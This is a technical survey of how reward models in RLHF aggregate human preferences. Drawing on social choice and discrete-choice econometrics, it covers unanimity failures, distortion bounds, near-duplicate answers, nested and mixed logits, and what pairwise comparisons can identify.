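If every voter prefers one option to another, a voting rule should at least rank the preferred option higher, a requirement called unanimity. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that Bradley–Terry fitting can violate this requirement when the score is a weighted sum of fixed features.

This version of their counterexample has three answers with two features each. Sixty percent of voters add up the two features, and 40 percent dislike the first and ignore the second. The two groups rank A, B and C in opposite orders. The best-fitting weights are 0.27 on the first feature and 0 on the second. The example then adds a nearly identical copy of each answer, and the copy of C has the features −0.001 and 0.002.

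| Answer | Features | Utility for the 60% | Utility for the 40% | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 1 | 3 | −2 | 0.54 |
| B | 1, 1 | 2 | −1 | 0.27 |
| C | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy of C | −0.001, 0.002 | 0.001 | 0.001 | about −0.0003 |

Every voter prefers the copy to C, but the fitted score ranks the copy lower. The large disputes over A, B and C determine both weights, while the tiny difference everyone agrees on barely affects the loss. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to a limited budget. When voters disagree, the loss penalizes large gaps between scores, so the fit can separate scores only so much, and it prioritizes pairs that are common or far apart.

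If the score can take any value for each answer, the problem disappears, because an answer that everybody prefers always has the higher Borda count. But Hollender and Kraiczy show that unanimity can still fail even for flexible models, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded weights. In an idealized setting with linear scores, they restore unanimity by changing the data so that compared answers differ by equal amounts and in every direction equally often.

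Ge and colleagues instead use a voting rule that ranks answers by how many others they beat in majority votes and considers only rankings that respect every unanimous preference. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) reaches similar guarantees with linear programs.

Ge and colleagues stress that their results are theoretical and that they did not set out to outperform RLHF. The answers ranked in the wrong order in the counterexample are almost identical, so the mistake does users almost no harm. Hollender and Kraiczy also concede that hundreds of raters are rarely unanimous. They consider the result more relevant to systems like Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of judging answers against written principles. In such systems a handful of principles take the place of the raters, and a fitted score could favour an answer that is less helpful and more toxic than another.

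### How much welfare pooling can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, put a number on the possible loss. They define distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility of the trained model, in the worst case. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and a user prefers answer $x$ to answer $y$ with probability $\sigma(\beta(u(x)-u(y)))$, where a larger $\beta$ means more reliable choices. If each user supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

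$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}},$$

however many users there are. At $\beta=5$ this is 2.53.

The proof uses a population whose choices don't reveal which answer has the highest average utility. Suppose $\beta=5$ and 20 percent of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0. The other 80 percent give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.1. The special answer then has an average utility of 0.20, and each other answer has 0.08. But the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one nearly cancel out, so every answer wins almost exactly half its comparisons against every other. If the shares are adjusted slightly to make the split exact, no method can tell from the comparisons which answer is special.

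RLHF has a worse guarantee than this minimum. With no penalty for moving away from the reference model, its worst-case distortion at $\beta=5$ is between 2.53 and 6.4. With the penalty, its distortion can grow exponentially in $\beta$. This can happen when raters mostly see comparisons with an answer C that the reference model almost never writes, because the scores of A and B then depend mainly on how often each beats C. The penalty discourages the model from writing C, which leaves it to choose between A and B. A tiny group that loves B can give B the higher score, even if A has a far higher average utility.

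Nash learning from human feedback reaches the minimum in every case Gölz and colleagues consider. It drops the score and looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture beats on average. But all these bounds are for the worst possible population, so they don't show how much a typical chatbot loses.

### Reward models that allow for differences

The distributional reward models of Siththaranjan and colleagues give each answer a range of possible utilities instead of a single score. In one version, the network outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer, and the probability that A beats B is

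$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A-\mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version spreads probability over a fixed list of utility values. Both draw the utilities of A and B independently, whereas in a mixed logit the same person's tastes apply to both answers.

The researchers tested the models on Anthropic data in which some raters had picked the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They combined the two sets and gave the models no labels to distinguish them. Then they checked how often each model ranked a harmful answer above a safe one when the prompt was a jailbreak, a request written to get around a chatbot's safeguards.

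| Reward model | Preferred the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| One score, helpfulness data only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| One score, harmlessness data only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| One score, combined data | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| List of utilities, combined data | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, judged by its lowest 1% | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Modelling the distribution did not help by itself, since the fourth model did worse on jailbreaks than the plain score. The gain came from judging each answer by the bottom of its range, which penalizes answers that some raters would hate. The models also helped diagnose whether the data mixed different goals. In the version with means and standard deviations, the answer's text explained 77 to 89 percent of the variation in utility when the raters shared a goal, and 53 percent when the data mixed two goals.

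Mixture models sort raters into a few groups and fit a reward model to each. Aouad and colleagues tried one that Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, which alternates between guessing each rater's group and refitting the groups' rewards. With two groups it did better than the single score, but with three or five it got worse. The sign estimator beat it every time without using any information about who made which choice.

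*MixDPO* (2026) borrows most directly from economics. It cites McFadden and Kenneth Train's work on the mixed logit and makes the strength of preference in DPO a random variable, so that some comparisons reflect firm opinions and others weak ones. Because only the strength varies, the model can't represent raters who want opposite things, such as those who like jokes and those who hate them.

Other models give each annotator a separate reward function. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) assumes that people weight the same features differently, and trains one model to infer a new person's weights from a few of their choices. Fitting 2,880 separate weights for each of 200 people takes 576,000 weights. A low-rank model needs fewer because it assumes that each person's reward is a blend of a few shared ones. With five shared rewards, the same 200 people need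 14,400 weights for the rewards and 1,000 for the blends. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* links personalized rewards to the random-effects models that statisticians already use for paired comparisons.

A developer who has estimated the groups' rewards still has to combine them. Under a max-min objective, the chatbot maximizes the utility of the worst-off group. In the jokes example, the chatbot would leave out the jokes, because the worst-off group gets −3 with them and 0 without. The rule ignores group size, so the chatbot would leave out the jokes even if only one user in a thousand disliked them.

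### Giving different people different answers

Personalization avoids having to compromise between users with different preferences. Suppose half the users get a utility of 1 from one answer and 0 from another, and the other half the reverse. Any policy that treats all users alike gives an average utility of 0.5, while a chatbot that conditions on each user's type can give everyone 1.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to groups that the developer names in advance and that may overlap, such as people over 60 and people who live in cities. Their method learns one policy from one comparison per user, and its guarantee holds for every group at once. The data it needs grow with the logarithm of the number of groups and in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. They tested it on people's ratings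 of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and other ratings to measure welfare. For the group that did worst, the best single mixture of coffees would have given 28 percent more utility than ordinary Nash learning and 8 percent more than the new method. If users' groups don't predict their tastes, the worst-case guarantee is no better than that of ordinary Nash learning.

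For chatbots, the evidence that general reward models miss individual tastes is fairly consistent. In *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a general reward model with 7 billion parameters scored between 66 and 75 percent, depending on the topic, on a test where near-perfect scores are possible, and larger models were not reliably better. *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) found that a language model often writes a suitable answer in one of several attempts, but general reward models fail to pick it. A ranker with about a million parameters picked better than reward models with 8 billion on all nine datasets. It learned from texts that users had written, so it needed no comparisons from each user. Success was measured by overlap in wording with those texts, which rewards imitating a user's style and may miss whether the answer was useful to them.

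### What defenders of the single score can reply

The simplest argument for a single utility function is that the data needed to fit anything richer seldom exist. Dai and Fleisig note that each rater sees only a small part of the possible answers, and that there is no guarantee about which raters judge which answers. Developers usually pool the comparisons without recording who made them. With one comparison per person, it is doubtful whether groups with different preferences can be recovered at all. Mixed logit models in transport research, by contrast, normally use several choices from each traveller, such as the nine in the Swissmetro survey.

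Modelling differences between people also requires more data. In Aouad and colleagues' simulation, each simulated user judged only five pairs, which is little information for sorting users into five groups. Each extra group also leaves fewer comparisons for each reward model, which the researchers suspect is one reason three groups did worse than two. A single score estimated from all the data can be more accurate than separate scores each estimated from a fifth of it, even if the single score is slightly biased.

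Measuring how well personalization works is also hard. *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization* (2026) trained reward models to predict how people rate personalized answers, but the predictions had a rank correlation of only about 0.3 with the human ratings. Trained annotators agreed with one another only moderately. An annotator judging an answer written for someone else has to guess that person's tastes, so the limited agreement is partly a reason to ask the users themselves.

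The deepest disagreement is over whether average utility is the right target. Aouad and colleagues defend it with a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which derives it from a few conditions on how individuals and society rank risky prospects. They admit that the theorem does not cover their own utilities, which describe outcomes without risk. Averaging also requires that one person's unit of utility be worth the same as another's. In the example with the jokes, a utility of −3 means only that members of the smaller group reject jokes 95 percent of the time. They might hate jokes, or they might dislike them mildly but very consistently. In the second case, the average that the pooled score fails to recover would not measure anybody's welfare.

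Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that comparisons can't in general recover average utility. They also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. A group that felt strongly enough about a conspiracy theory could outweigh a much larger number of people who mildly preferred the truth. Borda counts and majority votes both limit such a group's influence.

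Dai and Fleisig separate two tasks that a reward model performs at once, predicting what people would say about new answers and deciding how to combine the preferences of people who disagree. They find that RLHF research has concentrated almost entirely on prediction. A developer who fits the plain logit has still chosen a way to combine preferences, which is a Borda count over the answers that happened to be in the data.

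## Similar responses and the missing nests

The red and blue buses caused trouble because the logit treated two versions of one trip as separate alternatives. Transport planners can put the buses in a nest. Chatbot developers face the same problem more often, because a language model rarely words an answer the same way twice. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model's answers to one prompt tend to gather around a few ideas, so the same substantive answer recurs with different phrasing, order or length. A developer can merge exact copies before training, but near copies are harder to catch, and their number depends as much on how the developer sampled the answers as on what people like.

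### Two cats and a dog

*RLHF and IIA* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) shows that near copies can reverse a preference. Suppose a chatbot can send one of three messages, which praise dogs, cats and felines. Sixty percent of people prefer cats and don't care which word the message uses, while the other 40 percent prefer dogs. If everybody picks their favorite of the three, the cat lovers split evenly, and the shares are 0.3 for cats, 0.3 for felines and 0.4 for dogs.

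The logit reproduces these shares exactly by scoring the dog message ln(0.4/0.3) ≈ 0.29 above each of the others. The reward model then favours the message that most people like less. If the same people had compared two messages at a time, cats would have beaten dogs 60 to 40, and the dog message would have scored 0.41 below the cat message, since ln(0.4/0.6) ≈ −0.41.

The next stage of training enlarges these seemingly small gaps. Suppose the reference model sends each message a third of the time and the penalty weight $\tau$ is 0.1. The chatbot would then praise dogs 90 percent of the time if trained on the scores from the three-way choices, but 1 percent of the time if trained on the scores from pairs.

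More copies make the error worse. If the type of message most people prefer appears $k$ times and its rival once, the logit ranks that type first only if more than $k/(k+1)$ of people prefer it. The threshold is two-thirds for two copies and 75 percent for three.

Xu and colleagues also prove that standard reward learning and DPO go wrong in this way only when a query contains more than two responses, while two other training methods, inclusive learning and SLiC, can go wrong even with pairs. The latter two work directly with the probability that the language model gives to an exact wording.

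### Putting the cats in a nest

A nested logit that groups the two cat messages gives the dog message the probability

$$P(\text{dog})=\frac{e^{V_d}}{e^{V_d}+\left(e^{V_c/\lambda}+e^{V_f/\lambda}\right)^{\lambda}},$$

where $V_d$, $V_c$ and $V_f$ are the scores of the dog, cat and feline messages. People like the cat and feline messages equally, so $V_c=V_f$ and the bracket becomes $2^{\lambda}e^{V_c}$. Setting the probability to 0.4 and solving gives

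$$V_d-V_c=\lambda\ln 2-\ln 1.5.$$

At $\lambda=1$ this equals the plain logit's 0.29 in favour of dogs. As $\lambda$ approaches 0 it approaches −0.41, the value from pairwise comparisons. The sign changes at about $\lambda=0.58$, so any smaller $\lambda$ gives the right order, even if the analyst understates how alike the cat messages are.

The three shares can't determine $\lambda$, because any value can fit them with a suitable gap between the scores. The analyst also needs choices from a smaller set. Under the nested logit, adding the feline message should multiply the odds of choosing some cat message over the dog message by $2^{\lambda}$. In the example the odds are 1.5 both before and after, so $\lambda$ is at its limit of 0. If the cat messages' joint share had risen from 0.60 to 0.65, the odds would have grown by a factor of 1.24, implying a $\lambda$ of about 0.31.

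A mixed logit repairs the example without a nest. Suppose 60 percent of people favour both cat messages by 5 units of utility and 40 percent favour the dog message by 5. The model then predicts shares of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.40 for the three-way choice and 60 to 40 for one cat message against the dog message. The average utility of each cat message is 1 unit higher than that of the dog message. A correlated probit, which has normal errors that can move together, also repairs the example if the errors of the two cat messages are almost identical. But Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning Correlated Reward Models* that a developer can't learn such correlations from pairwise choices.

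For text, the mixed logit and the probit have a practical advantage over the nested logit, which requires someone to define the nests by hand. Two buses clearly belong together, but chatbot answers are harder to group. Two answers may agree on the facts and differ in tone, while a third shares the tone of one and the length of the other, and the basic nested logit puts each answer in only one nest. If a mixed logit or probit attaches tastes to features, each person assigns nearly the same utility to answers with nearly the same features, and nobody has to choose the groups.

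### How rich the features must be

Economists often justify the mixed logit by citing McFadden and Train's proof that it can approximate any random utility model. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (Chang, Narita and Saito, 2022, revised in August 2026) shows when this holds for a fixed list of options. Suppose there are $J$ options, each described by $K$ attributes, and the analyst may choose any distribution of tastes and add a constant for each option. The model can come arbitrarily close to every random utility model, in all choice sets at once, if and only if the attribute lists are affinely independent, meaning that no option's list is a weighted sum of the others' with weights that add up to one. As a rule of thumb, $K$ must be at least $J-1$. The same condition applies to a random-coefficient probit and to almost any other distribution of the errors.

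Three answers of 100, 200 and 300 words show why. If utility is linear in length, a person likes either the shortest or the longest answer best, apart from noise. Suppose half the raters rank the answers medium, long, short, and the other half rank them in the reverse order. A constant bonus for the medium answer would improve the fit for the first half and worsen it for the second. No mixture of tastes and constants reproduces both the three-way choices and the pairwise choices. Adding the square of the length is enough, because it gives two attributes for three options.

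The requirement is much weaker for a single choice set, where the constants alone can match any shares. Problems arise when the analyst predicts what happens after an option is added or removed, which is the usual reason to use a mixed logit.

Chang and colleagues applied the result to DVD sales data with four options and two attributes, one fewer than the linear mixed logit needs to produce every ranking. The model could not produce 12 of the 24 possible rankings. In their illustration, a shop must drop product 1 or product 2, and earns most from product 3. Half the customers want product 3. A quarter want product 1 and would switch to product 3 without it. The last quarter want product 2 and would leave without buying if it were gone. The shop should drop product 1, but the model can't represent much switching from 1 to 3, so a shop that relies on it may drop product 2 and lose the customers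 who wanted it.

A reward model easily meets the condition for any one prompt. The simulated users in Aouad and colleagues' experiment had 2,880 weights each, enough to cover up to 2,881 responses, and a developer seldom samples more than a few dozen. But no finite list of features covers every text a model could write. The theorem in *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* also shows only what a model could represent given the right distribution of tastes. A developer still has to estimate that distribution, and extra features make this harder, as the economists warn.

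### No nested reward model so far

Two searches of preprints posted since 2024 and one of the wider web found no nested logit or generalized extreme value models in RLHF, reward learning or preference optimization. Generalized extreme value models, a family that includes the nested logit, allow Gumbel errors to be correlated. The searches may have missed a paper, but the idea is clearly not in common use.

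*Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) extends DPO from pairs to larger sets and shows that many choice models could supply the training loss. It names the nested logit as one alternative to the plain logit but builds only two models, the plain logit and a Mallows model, which depends on the order of the responses but not on the size of the gaps between them. The Mallows model would not help the cat lovers, because with best-of-three data it fits best when the most often chosen message, the one about dogs, is ranked first.

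DPO's algebra allows nests. The sum $Z(x)$ adds the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt, and nested-logit probabilities depend only on differences between scores, so the sum still cancels. But Tang and Feng assume that a set of responses affects people's choices only through the responses' rewards. Under that assumption, three paraphrases, each with reward 1, get the same probabilities as three unrelated answers with the same rewards. Besides the rewards, a nested version would need information about which responses resemble one another.

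Cherapanamjeri and colleagues fitted a correlated probit, which models the resemblance between items, to people's choices of sushi, jokes and films. The fitted correlations formed something like nests, though none were specified in advance. The two volumes of *Kill Bill*, for example, had a correlation of 0.57. But the probit hardly predicted better than the logit. Given a person's ranking of four items, each model predicted which of two others that person would prefer. On one sushi dataset, the probit fitted to best-of-three choices was right 68 percent of the time, against 66 percent for the logit. The two were level on the jokes and most of the film data.

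The correlations mattered more for the choice of a menu. Under the logit, the best two kinds of sushi to offer were fatty tuna and tuna, which tend to please the same people. Under the probit, they were tuna and sea urchin, a divisive dish whose fans tend to like tuna less. More people found their favourite on the probit's menu. The same problem arises when a chatbot offers a user two drafts. Nobody tested the probit on chatbot responses, but for some of the films the researchers replaced item numbers with a language model's numerical description of each film. A reward model would need similar descriptions of responses, since hardly any response occurs twice.

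### Do pairs make the problem harmless?

An engineer could reply that raters nearly always see two responses at a time, so the cat lovers never split their vote. This is right when there are two types of message. Every comparison across types comes out 60 to 40 and every comparison within a type comes out even, so the logit fits perfectly however many copies the data contain.

Developers also have data in other forms. The table shows the cat message's fitted score minus the dog message's, assuming that each person ranks all the messages she likes above the rest and orders messages of the same type at random. A positive difference means that the scores put the two messages in the correct order.

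| Data and method | Two cat messages, one dog | Four cat messages, one dog |
|---|---|---|
| Separate pairs, plain logit | +0.41 | +0.41 |
| Best of the set, plain logit | −0.29 | −0.98 |
| Best of the set, split into winner–loser pairs | −0.29 | −0.98 |
| Top two in order, Plackett–Luce | +0.69 | −0.17 |
| Full ranking, Plackett–Luce | +0.69 | +1.01 |
| Full ranking, split into all pairs | +0.41 | +0.41 |

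Converting a best-of-three choice into pairs doesn't help. When a cat lover picks one of the two cat messages, that message gets a win over the dog message, but the other cat message gets no result against it. Each cat message therefore beats the dog message in only 30% of the sets and loses to it in 40%.

Full rankings contain the missing comparison. Tang and Feng note that OpenAI collected rankings for InstructGPT and converted each into all its pairs, which gives the right answer here. The Plackett–Luce model, which economists more often use for rankings, has the opposite bias. It counts each cat message that a cat lover ranks above the dog message as another loss for dogs. With four cat messages, it would put cats slightly ahead even if 60 percent of people preferred dogs.

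Logs of people at work are the hardest case, because they usually record only the chosen option. Xu and colleagues mention agents who choose among several suggested drafts. If a support worker sees four drafts, three of which offer a refund in different words, and picks the fourth, the log is weak evidence of whether workers in general prefer to offer refunds. A developer could group drafts that say the same thing and count choices between groups, which amounts to a nested logit with $\lambda$ at 0. The result would depend on how accurately the drafts were grouped.

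Developers have a reason to want larger sets. Tang and Feng sampled several responses to each prompt, had a reward model choose among them, and used the choices to fine-tune Llama-3-8B-Instruct. On the 805 questions of AlpacaEval 2, an AI judge preferred the DPO-trained version's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's 40 percent of the time. Training with the plain logit on the best of five responses raised this to 48 percent, while DPO on all the pairs implied by the top two reached 38 percent. But after a correction for answer length, the best-of-five logit and ordinary DPO both scored 41 percent.

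This experiment couldn't have shown the problem with near copies, because one reward model supplied every label. Similar responses split the vote only when voters disagree, and a single consistent judge picks the best response no matter how many others resemble it.

### When pairs fail too

Even with pairwise comparisons, adding a similar response can change the ranking once people disagree about three or more kinds of response. Suppose a chatbot has three descriptions of Paris, about romance, art and food. Romance beats art in 60 percent of comparisons and food in 55 percent, and art beats food in 70 percent. If every pair is equally common, the pooled fit ranks the descriptions by Borda count, so romance comes first with an average win rate of 57.5 percent and art second with 55. Now add a second description about food that people like exactly as much as the first. Nobody's opinion of art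 or romance has changed, but romance falls to 56.7 percent and art rises to 60, which puts art first. This happens because art beats food more often than romance does, and food now counts twice.

*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) proves that adding a response almost identical to an existing one can substantially shift the scores from the usual fit, which puts a small penalty on large scores. This can happen even if the data contain every pair and match the population's true preference rates.

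They also produced the effect with real text. GPT-4o-mini wrote descriptions of Paris and simulated three types of annotator, who gave different weights to food, art and romance. A neural reward model trained on the original comparisons gave romance the highest average score. When they added near copies, art scored highest.

Simulations in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) showed a similar reversal. With two options, RLHF gave nearly all the probability to the one the majority preferred, but adding a third option to the data shifted nearly all of it to the other original option. A maximal lottery, which mixes answers as Nash learning does, stayed with the majority's choice both times. Social choice theorists also use the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives" for this stability, but they mean that a group's ranking of two options shouldn't depend on a third.

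Procaccia and colleagues keep the plain logit but change how much each response counts. They place the responses in a space where similar texts lie close together, and weight each response by the share of the space that is nearer to it than to any other response. In a unit square with responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near copy of the last response at (0.9, 1) cuts that response's weight to 0.025 and gives the copy 0.395, while the other two weights barely change. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. The researchers prove that near copies can't move the resulting scores much, and in the Paris experiment the averages stayed roughly the same.

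The method does some of what a nest does without a new choice model, but the developer has to decide what counts as similar and how far the space extends. It also treats rare kinds of response as important simply because they are rare. The proof assumes plenty of comparisons for every pair, but in practice a response often appears in just one, so the researchers suggest grouping responses before fitting.

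They add that one prompt doesn't show how common the problem is, and that a language model's ordinary descriptions of Paris may not fall into such distinct types. A developer could test for the problem directly and cheaply by showing some raters two different answers and others the same two plus a paraphrase of one, then checking whether the paraphrase takes choices from the answer it rewords or from both equally.

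## What pairwise comparisons can and cannot identify

When raters see a third answer, such as a paraphrase of one of the other two, their choices contain information that a developer cannot get from any number of pairs. Economists treat this as a question of identification, meaning whether unlimited data would single out the true utilities or leave several candidates that predict the same choices.

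Pairwise comparisons identify less than one might infer from the fitted scores. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show that, with enough data, a Bradley–Terry fit recovers the share of raters who prefer one answer to the other for every pair in the data, if one set of scores can reproduce all those shares. Otherwise, the fit gives the scores whose predicted shares are closest on average, with more weight on pairs that appear often.

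Even a perfect fit doesn't prove that the scores measure anyone's utility. Pukdee and colleagues prove that if the winning and losing answers come from two independent sources, the Bradley–Terry model holds exactly. Suppose a developer pairs experts' answers with a small language model's and always counts the expert as the winner. An answer's score is then the logarithm of the experts' probability of writing it divided by the language model's. An answer that experts write three times as often as the language model does scores ln 3, or 1.10, whether or not any reader likes it.

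### Level

Raters don't compare an answer to one prompt with an answer to another, so their choices don't determine the level of each prompt's scores. Rawat works through an example in which an owner can keep or replace an engine with either low or high mileage. He starts from known rewards and computes the policy that RLHF and DPO aim for, with a penalty weight of 0.5. Then he inverts DPO's formula to work back from the policy to the rewards.

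| Mileage | Action | True reward | Reference probability | Trained probability | Reward read back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Keep | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.968 | 0.24 |
| Low | Replace | −0.50 | 0.40 | 0.032 | −1.26 |
| High | Keep | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.730 | 0.30 |
| High | Replace | −0.50 | 0.60 | 0.270 | −0.40 |

The true and recovered rewards predict the same choices because, in both, the reward for keeping the engine exceeds the reward for replacing it by 1.5 at low mileage and by 0.7 at high mileage. But the recovered rewards are 0.76 too low at low mileage and 0.10 too high at high mileage. The true reward for keeping the engine is five times as large at low mileage as at high mileage, while the recovered reward, shown in the last column, is slightly smaller at low mileage.

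The error matters once a choice affects what happens next. Suppose an engine always has high mileage the year after the owner keeps it, and low mileage the year after the owner replaces it. Replacing the engine every second year gives 1.0 − 0.5 over two years, or 0.25 a year, which is more than the 0.20 a year from running an old engine forever. With the rewards inferred from the policy, replacing every second year gives −0.08 and running an old engine forever gives 0.30, so the owner would never replace the engine.

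Some changes to a reward do no such harm, and Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, catalogue them. The best known is potential shaping, which gives every state a number $h(s)$ and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ to

$$r(s,a,s')+\delta\,h(s')-h(s),$$

where $\delta$ is the weight on the future. The agent collects a bonus on entering a state and pays it back on leaving, so the best decisions stay the same in every environment. Without discounting, the bonuses cancel over any round trip. The shifts in the engine example don't cancel. They take 0.66 from every two-year cycle of keeping and replacing, and add 0.10 to every year with an old engine.

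Some changes to the rewards leave decisions unchanged only while the environment stays the same. If an action leads to either of two outcomes with equal probability, rewards of 4 and 0 produce the same decisions as rewards of 2 and 2, because the action is worth 2 on average either way. If the probability of the first outcome rises to three in four, the action is worth 3 under the first set of rewards and still 2 under the second. An analyst who could not distinguish the two sets before the probabilities changed would not know which value to use to predict decisions afterwards.

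### Strong tastes or little noise

A logit model estimates tastes relative to noise, so the same ambiguity arises when comparing two raters. Suppose the first rater's estimated coefficients for accuracy and brevity are 2 and 1 in log-odds, and the second's are 1 and 0.5. The second rater may have weaker tastes or may choose less consistently.

Economists ran into this problem when comparing surveys, and in 1993 Joffre Swait and Jordan Louviere proposed a test of whether one group's coefficients are all the same multiple of the other's. If they are, a difference in noise alone can explain the gap between the groups. If the second rater had log-odds of 1 and 2 instead, no single multiplier would convert the first rater's log-odds into hers, and their tastes would have to differ.

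Later models let the multiplier vary from person to person. Stephane Hess and Kenneth Train argued in 2017 that a mixed logit with freely correlated coefficients already allows for this, because a multiplier that raises all of a person's coefficients together is one pattern of correlation among tastes. If people who care a lot about price also appear to care a lot about time, the analyst can't tell whether they have stronger tastes or choose more consistently.

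Reward modellers have taken up the same idea. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, borrow an economists' model of varying scale to describe how reliable each annotator is. All annotators share one reward $r$, and an annotator with characteristics $x$ prefers answer A to answer B with probability

$$\sigma\big(s(x)\,(r_A-r_B)\big),\qquad s(x)=\psi_0(x)+\gamma\cdot\psi(x).$$

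The method estimates $\gamma$ and the reward in alternating steps. It works only if $\psi_0$ is known and not zero everywhere. Without $\psi_0$, doubling $\gamma$ and halving the reward would leave every probability unchanged.

The condition amounts to choosing whose reliability serves as the unit. If novices prefer A to B 62 percent of the time and experts 82 percent, the log-odds are about 0.5 and 1.5. With the novices' reliability fixed at 1, the reward gap is 0.5 and the experts are three times as reliable. With the experts' fixed at 1, the gap is 1.5 and the novices are a third as reliable. The ratio is three either way, but reading it as a ratio of reliabilities assumes that both groups want the same thing. The model also allows negative values of $s(x)$, which Liu and colleagues interpret as adversarial behaviour, although a group with the opposite tastes would produce the same choices.

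*Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also fits a scale to preference data, but it does not assume that the scale measures annotators' noise, because disagreement can also come from an unclear task or from real differences in preference.

### Correlated tastes

The correlated probit has a more serious identification problem. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that with three or more options, infinitely many combinations of average utilities and correlations produce exactly the same pairwise choice probabilities.

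This is clearest when all options have the same average utility, because each option in a pair is then chosen half the time, whatever the correlations. For example, three answers A, B and C could have utilities with mean 0 and variance 1, with C independent of the other two and only the correlation between A and B allowed to vary.

| Correlation of A and B | Any pair | C chosen from all three | A and B, each |
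|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 50% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 38.5% | 30.8% |
| 0.8 | 50% | 42.8% | 28.6% |
| Almost 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The last row is the example of the two buses and the car. A developer could not use pairwise comparisons alone to distinguish it from the second row, where the answers have nothing in common.

Unequal averages don't help, because the model has more free parameters than there are pairwise percentages. Three options give three percentages, but once the scale is fixed the model has four free parameters, two for the averages and two for how the utilities vary together. Ten options give 45 percentages and 53 free parameters.

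Best-of-three choices supply the information that pairs lack. The proof by Cherapanamjeri and colleagues uses the probabilities of complete rankings of three options, which an analyst can calculate from best-of-three choices and pairs. The chance that a person ranks A, B, C in that order equals the chance that she prefers B to C minus the chance that B is her favourite of the three. The difference between A and B must have the same variance in every triple that contains both, so the proof can use shared pairs to put all the triples on one scale.

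The amount of data this takes grows with the square of the number of options, and provably no method can do much better in that respect. But the upper bound on the data needed also grows with the 24th power of one over the probability of the rarest ranking of three options, so if that probability is 0.1, the bound contains a factor of 10²⁴. The experiments are a better guide to what is practical.

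In simulations with equal averages and strong correlations, a probit fitted to pairs predicted 50 percent of new choices correctly, no better than chance. Fitted to best-of-three choices, it predicted 79 percent correctly. On real choices of sushi, jokes and films, the probit fitted to pairs did worse than the plain logit in all 16 versions of the data, by one to five percentage points. It also found correlations in simulated data that had none, and recommended a different sushi menu, eel and fatty tuna. So for a developer with only pairs, assuming no correlation was safer than trying to estimate it.

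### Raters who want opposite things

The mixed logit has the same weakness. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, consider a population in which half the people have tastes $\beta$ and the other half $-\beta$. In every pair, this population chooses each option half the time, so its pairwise data are the same as if everyone were indifferent.

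The ambiguity also arises when raters are split unevenly. Suppose answers differ only in length. In one population, 70 percent of raters put a weight of 2 on each unit of length and 30 percent put a weight of −2. In another, 40 percent put a weight of 2 on it and 60 percent are indifferent. The two populations choose between any two answers in the same proportions, but their choices differ when raters pick one of three answers with lengths of 0, 1 and 2.

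| Population | Longer of two answers, one unit apart | Best of three: short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% for length, 30% against | 65% | 27% | 12% | 61% |
| 40% for length, 60% indifferent | 65% | 21% | 25% | 55% |

People with strong views in either direction rarely pick the medium answer, while indifferent people pick it a third of the time. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a 2012 theorem by Jeremy Fox and colleagues, which shows that under mild conditions one choice per person from three options identifies the whole distribution of tastes. The theorem requires enough variation in the options' features and assumes that utility is a weighted sum of features the analyst already knows. The second condition is harder to meet for chatbot answers. Chidambaram and colleagues also report that their own method, which sorts raters into types and trains a language model for each, worked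 better with three-way comparisons than with pairs.

Pairwise comparisons give more information about the average taste than about the spread. Both populations in the table have an average weight of 0.8. When two answers differ by a tiny amount, the share of people who pick the longer one exceeds one half by about a quarter of the average weight times the difference. In principle, a developer could therefore learn the average from nearly identical answers. But answers 0.01 units apart would split 50.2 to 49.8, and it would take about 250,000 comparisons to get an estimate twice as large as its standard error. The method doesn't work for features that are either present or absent, such as jokes or a refusal, because the difference between the answers can't be made tiny.

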